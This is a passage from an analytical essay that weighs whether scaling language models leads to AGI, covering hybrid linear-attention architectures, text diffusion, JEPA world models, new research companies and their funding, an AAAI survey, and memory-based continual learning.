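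Yet both networks were language models with the same objective, and they learned from the same human text. By the border set out earlier, a system leaves the recipe only when two of three things change: the network, the objective, and human-made data as the main source of competence. Replacing one network with the other changed only the first. The most important architectural advance of the past decade would therefore not have counted as leaving the recipe, and a smaller one is unlikely to. A steeper exponent for predicting text would help language models reach AGI sooner, if they can reach it at all, so it would be consistent with N.

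### Cheaper transformers

Mixture of experts replaces the single large network in the feed-forward part with many small ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 896 experts in such a layer and uses 16 per token. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable values), of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active for any one token. The unused experts add room for knowledge without adding much computation, which raises *k* in the formula.

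Sparse attention changes the other part. In ordinary attention, the network computes three vectors for each token: a query *q*, a key *u* and a value *v*. The output for token *t* is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to *t*, and the weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(*q*ₜ · *u*ⱼ). Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, named after the laboratory that developed it, adds a small learned indexer that selects which earlier tokens get a full comparison. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that in K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 successor to K3, the indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query. For the millionth token of a text, that cuts the number of full comparisons by a factor of nearly 500. The tokens it skips remain available at the next step.

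Neither method changes the objective or the data, and the network remains recognisably the same, so both fall within the recipe on any reading of it.

### Replacing most of the attention layers

Linear attention goes further. If the designer drops the exponential, the weight on token *j* becomes simply *q*ₜ · *u*ⱼ, and the sum over earlier tokens can be rearranged so that the network no longer has to keep them. It keeps one matrix S instead, and updates it at each token:

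Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ, with output Sₜᵀ*q*ₜ

The matrix works as a lookup table in which keys retrieve values. Its size is fixed, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets. In the 2025 model Kimi Linear, keys and values have 128 numbers each, so the matrix holds 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention head of that width stores 256 numbers for every token, so it takes more memory than the matrix after 64 tokens.

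The saving has a price. The simple update only ever adds, so old entries pile up and interfere with new ones. The *delta rule* deals with part of this. Before writing, the layer looks up what the matrix already holds under the new key and stores only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*u*ₜ(*v*ₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀ*u*ₜ)ᵀ

Here *b*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. If a text says a meeting is on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, this rule can overwrite the day. A variant, Gated DeltaNet, also multiplies the old matrix by a forgetting factor at each step. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate forgetting factor for each feature, so some kinds of information can fade faster than others. State-space layers in the same family, such as Mamba-2, use the forgetting factor without the delta rule. All of them start over with each new text, unlike designs meant to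 keep a lasting memory.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear attention head of dimension *d* is a recurrent network with a hidden state of *d*² + *d* numbers. Designers have therefore gone back to a relative of the LSTM, the recurrent network that lost in 2020, with a larger memory and better rules for writing to it. It still has the LSTM's weakness that a memory of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long text word for word. A standard test is to give a model a string of random letters and ask for it in reverse, which is easy if the model can look back at the letters but hard if it has only a summary of them.

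Hybrids get round this by keeping some ordinary attention layers. Kimi Linear repeats three linear layers and one full-attention layer, and since the linear layers need no growing cache, its memory use on long texts falls by up to 75%. K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full ones. The pattern has spread well beyond Moonshot:

- Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 48 linear layers and 16 with attention, according to Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*.
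- Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 that combine compression with sparse attention, as Raschka describes in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.
- Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super uses Mamba-2 layers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra repeats the design at 550 billion parameters, according to traeai's *LLM 研究论文*, a list of papers from early 2026.

gmagazine reports that Z.ai and Alibaba arrived at nearly identical designs independently and released them within a day of each other. Independent discovery would be good evidence that the design is close to the best available. But Moonshot had published its linear-attention code in 2025, and Z.ai uses that very layer, so at least some of the agreement comes from reading the same papers.

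MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its M1 model as a hybrid but returned to full attention for M2, as Lynskey notes in slides on *Beyond Standard LLMs*. He describes the hybrids as trading a little accuracy for much greater efficiency on long texts.

### What matched comparisons have found

Moonshot disputes that hybrids have to give up accuracy. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims that its hybrid is the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives some of the paper's scores.

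| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

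The hybrid scores higher than the full-attention model on most rows, usually by a small amount. It also improved faster when the researchers trained both models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Its practical advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues report up to six times the output of the full-attention model with a million tokens of context, which matters a great deal to a company that wants its models to reason for hours.

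A separate experiment in the same work varied the ratio of linear to full attention layers in a smaller model and measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The model scored 5.65 with three linear layers to one full layer, 5.77 with full attention alone, and 5.82 with fifteen linear layers to one full layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) does not support the surprisingly poor result for full attention. The study covered 72 models, half with 340 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, using six kinds of linear attention at five ratios. The ratio hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but their recall of earlier details improved as the share of full attention rose.

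The hybrid may have done better in Moonshot's ratio experiment because the training settings, which were the same for every model, happened to suit it. Moonshot's scaling experiments are more convincing on this point. At five sizes from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, the researchers tuned the settings for full attention and used them unchanged for the hybrid, which still came out ahead.

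The 72-model study also shows a limitation of the scaling law. Two models can have almost the same average loss but differ in how well they retrieve a name from 50 pages back, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on doing so. Someone who tracks only L could miss a decline in ability.

None of these results shows that the exponent changed. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so any one layer's share of the total shrinks as layers are added. In *Attention Residuals*, a related Moonshot paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let each layer take a learned mixture of the earlier outputs. They trained models of five sizes, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters, and fitted curves without the E term. According to a summary of the work, the fits were L = 1.891 × C^(−0.057) for the old design and L = 1.865 × C^(−0.057) for the full version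 of the new one, with the same exponent to three decimal places.

The exponents are equal, so the whole improvement is a multiplier:

*k* = (1.891/1.865)^(1/0.057) ≈ 1.27

A version that needs fewer computing resources, which Moonshot uses in large models, matched a standard transformer trained with 1.25 times the computing power. Five small models can't fix an exponent to the third decimal place, so this version's fitted exponent of 0.058 doesn't establish that its curve is steeper. Even if the difference is real, multiplying the computing power by a million would increase the advantage by only about another 27%. At 48 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the new design matched or beat the old one on all 15 tests. The largest gain was 7.5 points, on a set of graduate-level science questions.

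K3 combines linear attention, these new connections between layers and a larger pool of experts. Kimi (2026) claims about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of the previous model, K2, but the figure includes gains from better data and training methods. If the factor of 1.25 carried over unchanged, everything else would account for a factor of 2. With the exponent of 0.057, a multiplier of 2.5 lowers the loss by about 5%. A company is unlikely to train a model of K3's size twice just for a comparison, so nobody can be sure that small-scale curves hold at that size.

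K3 does at least show that a hybrid can come close to the best language models of its time. The research firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 57.1 on version 4.1 of its index of general ability, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Those scores are from the summer, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Raschka observes that most of K3's new components exist to make it cheaper to run. Companies would want cheaper language models whether N or D is true, so the spread of hybrids has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

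### Text generated by diffusion

A standard language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with every token in a passage hidden and fills them in over several rounds. In each round, it predicts all the hidden tokens at once and keeps the most confident predictions. If it keeps 20 tokens per round, a 1,000-token passage takes 50 rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

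The most common training method hides a random fraction of the tokens in a real text and trains the model to restore them. The error for each hidden token is again −log *p*. With a suitable weighting, the total is an upper bound on the kind of loss measured for left-to-right models, so the two kinds of model can be roughly compared on the same passage.

Filling in several tokens at once can go wrong because the model chooses each one independently. If a sentence could equally well end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that picks both words in the same round will give each first word and each second word a probability of one half, so half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling in fewer tokens per round reduces the problem but is slower. However, the model can use text on both sides of a gap, which helps when editing the middle of a program.

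A diffusion language model has a different training objective, but its network is usually still a transformer, one that can use later text as well as earlier text, and its competence still comes from predicting what people wrote. Because only one part of the recipe has changed, the model stays inside it.

### Predicting representations

LeCun wants to change what models predict. He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. According to the Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a JEPA compresses its input into an abstract state and makes its predictions there, whereas a generative model predicts the words or pixels themselves.

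Take a video with its second half missing. One network, the encoder *f*, turns the visible half *x* into a vector. Another, *g*, turns the missing half *y* into a vector, and a predictor P tries to get from the first vector to the second. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the target:

error = ‖P(*f*(*x*)) − *g*(*y*)‖²

The advantage is clearest for video. The exact movement of every leaf on a tree is unpredictable and seldom matters. A network trained to predict pixels with squared error does best by averaging over the possible movements, which produces a blur. A JEPA's encoder can discard the leaves' movement and keep the fact that a branch is about to fall.

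This freedom means both encoders could turn every video into the same vector, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything. Designers prevent this collapse by, for example, making *g*'s weights a slow running average of *f*'s, or adding a penalty when the vectors for different videos are too similar. Language models don't have this problem because the next token is a fixed target.

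LeCun's argument is also weaker for text. A writer has already left out most of the unpredictable detail, and a language model can give a separate probability to each possible next token, so it doesn't have to average them. The dispute is then whether predicting tokens produces good abstract representations anyway. Transformer describes two experiments that support different answers. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that its internal activity contained a representation of the board, which it used to play. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal representations was full of impossible routes.

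The Othello result shows that predicting tokens can produce a model of a world, though the New York result shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee one. A supporter of N can argue that failures like the New York one should shrink with more data, while a supporter of D can reply that they will keep occurring wherever the training text is sparse. Neither experiment used a model comparable to frontier models, so they do little to settle the dispute.

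A JEPA has a different objective from a language model. If it also learns mainly from raw video and the results of its own actions, its data differs too, and it falls outside the recipe. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a step in that direction. According to Transformer, it controlled a robot that moved unfamiliar objects on command. A JEPA trained only on human text would be a less clear case, but it would still fall within the recipe under the two-answer convention because only its objective differs.

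The encoders in a JEPA may well be transformers, so a system can use transformers without following the recipe. K3.1 Pro still follows the recipe, although it changes nearly every part of the transformer.

| Change | Network | Objective | Main source of competence | Inside the recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, sparse attention | Nearly the same | Same | Human-made data | Yes |
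| Linear-attention and state-space hybrids | Different | Same | Human-made data | Yes |
| Text diffusion | Nearly the same | Different | Human-made data | Yes |
| JEPA trained on video and action | Often a transformer | Different | Recordings and its own experience | No |

### What closed laboratories don't publish

Most of the designs above come from companies that release their models' weights, which usually aren't the companies with the strongest models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture and even the model's size, and the leading closed laboratories have mostly kept such details of their flagship models secret since. GPT-5.6 Sol could be a conventional transformer or a hybrid more extreme than K3, and few people outside OpenAI would know.

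Secrecy and rumour weaken the evidence from both a reported move and the absence of a report. As an example with invented figures, suppose the probability that at least one closed laboratory has moved its best models outside the recipe by some date is 5% under N and 30% under D. If every laboratory published its designs, news of a move would favour D by 6 to 1, and the absence of news would favour N by about 1.4 to 1. Now suppose that outsiders hear about a real move only 30% of the time, and that there is a 5% chance of a false report whether or not a move has happened. A report then favours D by only about 2 to 1, because it may well be false, and the absence of a report favours N by less than 1.1 to 1.

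Outsiders can look for hints of new architectures in hiring, prices and speeds. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has recruited Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. This shows that the company is looking for alternatives, but it would probably do that under either thesis. A sudden fall in the price of very long conversations might mean that a laboratory had adopted linear attention, but it might also mean that the company had bought better chips or decided to lose money for a while.

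Even with open weights, outsiders can inspect a model's layers but cannot tell from them which data produced its abilities or how much of its training used each objective. Those are two of the three criteria for whether it is still a language model. Outsiders therefore also need an honest technical report, and companies have become less forthcoming about data than about layers.

The companies that publish may also differ from those that don't. A developer whose customers run the model on their own machines has a strong reason to make it small and fast, so open models may use more efficiency measures than closed ones. Ten open hybrids are therefore not enough to safely infer that the closed laboratories have made the same choice.

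### When a laboratory drops the transformer

Whether a laboratory has abandoned the transformer already depends on the definition used. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka classes Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as transformers with state-space components, but classes two similar hybrids, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, as state-space models with transformer components. He concedes that all four could be classed together. No layer in Moonshot's K3.1 Pro makes a full comparison with every earlier token, so by a strict definition Moonshot has already dropped the central mechanism of the 2017 design, although it still builds on the same training recipe.

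If a leading laboratory announced next year that its new flagship model had no attention layers, but the model still learned mainly from human text, the announcement should barely change the odds between N and D. N is compatible with engineers finding a more efficient network for the same job, and they have already found several. If the laboratory also reported that the old design had stopped improving, the evidence for D would come from that stall rather than from the new architecture.

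A change in what the network learns to predict and where it gets its experience would favour D. A good signpost would be a general-purpose system that ranked among the three best on a public index and had used most of its training computation on data other than human text, with an objective other than predicting human-made tokens. Its developers would have to publish enough for someone else to check this. The evidence would be stronger if the system's scores rose more steeply with computing power than those of language models on the same tasks. The comparison would have to use task scores rather than training losses, because a loss based on the distance between two vectors is not on the same scale as one based on the probability of the next word.

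Such a system would probably also contain a language model, if only to communicate with its users, so its builders could cite it as evidence for either thesis. One way to decide between them would be to replace the language model with a much weaker one and run the tests again. If the system could still plan and solve unfamiliar problems, even if it described its solutions badly, most of its competence would have come from outside the language model.

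## Researchers and money moving to other methods

Outsiders can see which researchers leave a closed laboratory and how much money investors give them, though they can rarely see what the laboratory is training. In the first four months of 2026, three companies founded by famous researchers raised about a billion dollars each to work on something other than language models.

### The new companies

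Yann LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. That December he was seeking €500 million, according to Fortune (2025). AMI Labs announced a round of $1.03 billion, or about €890 million, in its *Official launch* (2026), dated 10 March. This was nearly 80% more than the target. The investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

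AMI is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. It uses LeCun's JEPA design, which predicts abstract states instead of words or pixels. LeCun expects language models to become more useful, especially for writing code, but he told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". His reasons include the models' lack of lasting memory and of grounding in the physical world, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He said the same about human-level intelligence in a lecture at Sciences Po in September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That month his co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable, according to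 Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. AMI has no results yet that show whether its approach works.

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026 and worked on AlphaZero, the program that mastered board games without human examples. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 中财网. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, one of the company's investors, summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They describe an agent that learns everything, from motor skills to science, from the consequences of its own actions in a world built to teach it. Such a system would have a different objective and different training data from a language model, so its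 success would be a clear case of D. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company gave six more people the title of co-founder in September. Four of them came from DeepMind.

Jerry Tworek, one of the founders, changed his mind. At OpenAI he described himself as a believer in reinforcement learning as the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an August article in a Chinese technology publication, gives his account of what went wrong. Researchers designed training tasks for the abilities they wanted, then tested the models on similar tasks, so scores rose. But the gains did not fully carry over to users' vague and changing problems. He concluded that the models lacked the more basic ability to keep learning after release.

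Tworek founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. Anil separately objects to the transformer's fixed number of layers. Each token passes through a few dozen to about a hundred of them, which limits how many steps of computation the model can do in sequence before it has to produce output. Writing out a chain of thought adds steps, but only one token at a time, so hard problems become slow and expensive. Anil regards chain of thought as a patch for a defect in the architecture. The founders say their replacement need not discard the transformer completely. If it changes both the network and the signal the model learns from, it will fall outside the language-model recipe.

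The fourth well-known company, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, is harder to count as a bet against language models. It generates three-dimensional environments that people can explore, with possible uses in games, visual effects and robotics. A company that held N could want the same product, since simulated worlds are useful for training a language model to act. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. On 28 September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in stock. The deal should close by the end of the year, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*, and Li will then become AMD's chief scientist. Her stated reason for the deal is that her team needs to be "closer to the hardware", as Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports. AMD hopes to learn what future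 models will require of its chips.

Some smaller ventures fit other cases. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. He says current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, which almost exactly matches the definition of O. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, raised $13.5 million for Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. That approach is also closer to O than to D. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, has raised $110 million for AI that improves on the job. Its system works with existing models and mostly adjusts the instructions and tools around them, so a supporter of N could easily have funded it.

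A company's label is a poor guide to its method. AMI's own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

### Doubts at the large laboratories

AMI, Ineffable and World Labs raised a total of $3.13 billion in these rounds. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal for one startup's technology, Character.AI's, and the return of some of its staff, chiefly Noam Shazeer. Shazeer then helped lead work on Gemini. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, where he leads research on model architecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

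OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had wanted to hire Shazeer since the company's earliest days and that it "only took 10 years", as Quartz (2026) reports. Altman's wish to hire him is therefore older than the transformer and can't be a response to its limits. The hire doesn't show that Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, has lost faith in it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation". Transformer also quotes him as giving a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Reasoning models were a big idea that stayed inside the recipe, and a missing idea might too, so his forecast isn't the same as a 50% probability for N. If there were a 40% chance that a missing idea would stay inside the recipe, and nothing else would replace the recipe, his probability for N would be 0.5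 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. That probability would be lower if some of the "innovation" in the other half of his forecast also meant replacing the recipe.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He clearly thinks more scale alone won't be enough, partly because models generalise worse than people. But his remark leaves open the same question of whether research would repair the recipe or replace it.

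### Why a laboratory that believes in scaling funds alternatives

Suppose a laboratory gives N a 90% chance and values reaching AGI at $200 billion. A research programme on other methods would cost $1 billion. It would be useless if N is true, but if N is false it would raise the laboratory's chance of reaching AGI by 10 percentage points. The expected return is:

0.1 × 0.1 × $200 billion = $2 billion

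The programme is worth twice its cost, even though the laboratory thinks there is a 90% chance it will be wasted. It would remain worth funding until the laboratory's confidence in N passed 95%. An outsider can therefore infer from the programme's existence only that the laboratory is not almost certain of N.

The share of the budget tells more. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on an approach adds the same amount to the value of pursuing it, if that approach is the right one. Let *p* be the laboratory's probability for N and *x* the share it spends on language models. It should then choose *x* to maximise:

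*p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*)

The maximum is at *x* = *p*, so a laboratory that assigns N a probability of 90% would spend 10% of its budget on alternatives. With a research budget of $20 billion, that is $2 billion, more than LeCun or Silver raised. A billion-dollar programme on alternatives inside a frontier laboratory could therefore be consistent with great confidence in language models.

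Investors need even less doubt. If Ineffable's $5 billion valuation included the new money, $1.1 billion bought 22% of the company. If success would make the company worth $500 billion and failure would make it worthless, the investors break even at a 1% chance of success, ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting. They may also profit even if nobody reaches AGI. World Labs' valuation rose from a reported $5 billion to $8.2 billion in seven months, before anyone knew whether N was true.

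A supplier can sell to both sides of the argument without taking part in it. Nvidia has invested in AMI, World Labs and Noeri, but it also sells chips to language-model companies, so it does well in most outcomes. Google develops language models, but in June its cloud division agreed to supply computing power to Ineffable, which Adshead (2026) describes as "anti-LLM" in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

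### What a founder's belief is worth

A founder who gives up a senior post to pursue another method probably means what he says, but his belief may be only loosely related to whether he is right. The following invented probabilities show how much weaker his move is as evidence that he is right than as evidence that he is sincere.

| | If N is true | If D is true |
|---|---|---|
| A given researcher comes to doubt N | 0.4 | 0.6 |
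| A doubter founds a rival company | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A believer founds one anyway | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total probability that the researcher founds one | 0.046 | 0.064 |

A doubter is ten times as likely as a believer to found such a company, so its existence is strong evidence that the founder is a doubter. But it favours D over N by only 0.064 to 0.046, or about 1.4 to 1. The ratio could never exceed 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, however strongly belief affected action, because belief tracks the truth only that well in this example. Four independent founders would favour D by about 3.7 to 1. Real founders have read the same papers and argued with one another for years, so four of them would be much weaker evidence.

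The agreement among founders who want to replace language models is weaker evidence than it looks. They will all have a reason for thinking language models need replacing, whether such people are 5% of the field or 80%. They also have a commercial reason to choose another method, because a new company with a billion dollars can't outspend OpenAI on scaling and needs something else to offer investors if it wants to compete. The people who stay at OpenAI or Anthropic are selected for the opposite view, and many of them own shares whose value depends on language models, so their confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks.

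The size of the discount should depend partly on the founder's history. LeCun has spent decades promoting other architectures, and Silver studied under Sutton and has worked on reinforcement learning ever since. Both would probably have started much the same companies if N were true. Tworek's move is better evidence because he worked on the experiment he had expected to succeed, saw results that outsiders did not, and turned against his own speciality. It is still one man's reading of those results, and his forecast of AGI in 2025 is a reason for some caution about his judgement of what comes next.

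### The AAAI survey

A survey avoids some of this selection by also asking people who have not staked their careers on an answer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included one in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

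The question is close to a question about N, if "current AI approaches" means language models and the methods around them, but it doesn't separate D from O. LeCun, who expects another kind of deep learning to succeed, and Sutton, who wants to rework deep learning from the ground up, could both have answered "very unlikely". The 76% might be almost all people who think like LeCun, which would support the broad thesis, or almost all people who think like Sutton, which would count against it. Also asking whether some other form of deep learning would suffice would have shown how the group divides.

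The result also doesn't mean that the field gives N a probability of 24%, because someone who gives it 45% and someone who gives it 5% can both answer "unlikely". The respondents were mostly academics, and few of them had trained a frontier model. They had seen at most the first reasoning models when they answered, so the survey records expert doubt at the start of 2025. It would be more useful now if the AAAI repeated it with the same wording, because a large change in either direction would show how people with no company to defend had judged the evidence since then.

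### When the laboratories would switch

Large laboratories may know more than any of these groups, and moving their own training to another method would be expensive enough that a decision to do so should be taken seriously. But if Scott Alexander is right in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, they won't switch until scaling stalls. Even then, he expects the switch to cause little delay, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, and the computers for that now exist.

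On that account this signpost will come late, after the stall itself has already moved the odds.

The hires and projects so far came while language models were improving, which counts against the literal version of his claim, that laboratories "won't risk pursuing" new paradigms while scaling continues to work. OpenAI has Shazeer working on architectures. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", and Meta later hired away Tim Brooks, who was leading that work.

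It is still the cheap exploration that the hedging example predicts, and Alexander's argument still holds if it is about the main training budget. The departures even support his argument. Silver said he wanted a place where "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish", which suggests that DeepMind did not offer this after thirteen years. The startups may therefore be developing proposals that the laboratories will adopt later.

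It would be a useful sign if a leading laboratory moved at least a quarter of its training computation to a system outside the recipe while its language models were still improving at their usual rate. Because the models were still improving, the move could not be a simple reaction to a stall, and a laboratory that was 90% confident in N would have little reason to move so much. Neither the hires nor the startups' funding rounds come near that threshold.

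## Learning after deployment

Jerry Tworek founded Core Automation after concluding that language models cannot keep learning once they are in use. A language model's weights normally stay the same throughout its service, whereas a new employee who is a burden for the first month may be indispensable after two years.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper about a new benchmark, gives a formula that covers most ways of attempting it:

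(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights and *s* for everything the system keeps outside them, such as notes. The new experience is *e*, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. Some methods change only *s*, some change θ, and a few change both.

Changing θ risks catastrophic forgetting, a problem known since 1989 in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Gradient descent reduces the error only on the current examples, so it can damage older abilities that depend on the same weights. Suppose a model scores 80% on contracts after training on contracts, but only 50% after further training on tax returns. The usual measure, backward transfer, averages such changes over all earlier tasks, and is −30 points here. Mixing old examples into the new training data limits the damage, but requires more computation as the history grows.

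### Patel's bottleneck

The best-known case for treating the lack of learning after deployment as the main obstacle to AGI is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten, even though short tasks with text as input and output ought to suit a language model. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but the models did not improve because he had no way to give them general feedback that lasted.

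Patel compares rewriting a prompt to teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never held a saxophone. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

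Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries preserve only part of what a model learns. The coding assistant Claude Code, which summarizes long sessions, sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work is text.

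Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He offered an even bet that by 2032 a system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected AI's value to rise suddenly at that point, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's reply *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, objected that the inability to learn on the job was not what held models back in most useful work. He said that in software they failed at tasks that take a person three hours mainly because they were bad agents or got confused. Models can now finish much longer software tasks, even though their weights are still frozen after release, so he seems to have been right about software. Podcast editing may be a better example of work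 that requires learning a particular employer's taste.

Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. If he is right, the probability of D rises, but the missing method may be a small addition. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied that this sort of limitation holds until somebody discovers "a magic trick". His example was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which stayed within the recipe.

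### Notes and a long context

The simplest method does not change the model's weights. After a task, the agent writes what it learned in a file. Before the next task it searches the file, and the surrounding software puts the results into the context window. Storage costs almost nothing, but the model has to process the retrieved text again each time. Keeping the whole history in the context window avoids the search until the window is full. If a day's work produces 50,000 tokens, a million-token window fills in 20 working days.

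Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on this method too early. A user could supply dozens of edited paragraphs as examples of his style, or have the model record the reason for an optimisation in a code comment, so that the comment would be in its context before it removed anything. An AI company can also restart a model from the same state as many times as it likes, which a saxophone teacher cannot do with a student. Mowshowitz suspects that about ten such tricks together would solve Patel's problem without resembling human learning.

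Notes can also make an agent perform worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents that repaired code from several recurring families of tasks. With one shared store, advice from one family misled the agent in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, storing the advice by family raised average performance by 0.063 over the shared store and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared store was slightly worse than no updates at all.

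Notes also go out of date. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a frozen model played unfamiliar puzzle games and kept all its knowledge in a directory of scripts and notes. When the task changed, every model in the study filed new knowledge separately instead of reconciling it with the old. Stale notes then hurt performance until the researchers repaired the memory.

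Even so, some memory is usually better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory, using ten models over 346 rounds of tasks, and every combination with memory beat the same software without it. Adding a separate memory system to the software's own notes helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that such systems provide only the fast half of learning and still need a slow half that turns single episodes into durable knowledge. A supporter of N can reply that a well-organised library is durable too. The disagreement depends on whether an agent keeps getting better at the work as its library grows.

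Companies have started to sell memory as a feature. Meta's Muse Wonder has "active memory", which the company describes as "the ability to carry what matters to you across conversations", according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. This description fits stored notes and doesn't mention any change to the weights. It is also Meta's own account, and it doesn't compare the model with and without the memory.

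### How much agents gain from experience

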